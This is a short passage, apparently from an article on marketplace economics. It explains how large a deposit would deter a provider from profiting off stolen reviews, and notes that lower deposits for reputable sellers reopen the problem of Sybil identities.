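A provider that expects to make $1,000 from stolen reviews and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught would need to deposit more than $10,000. A marketplace could ask for a smaller deposit from sellers with a good record, but Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back the problem of Sybil identities.
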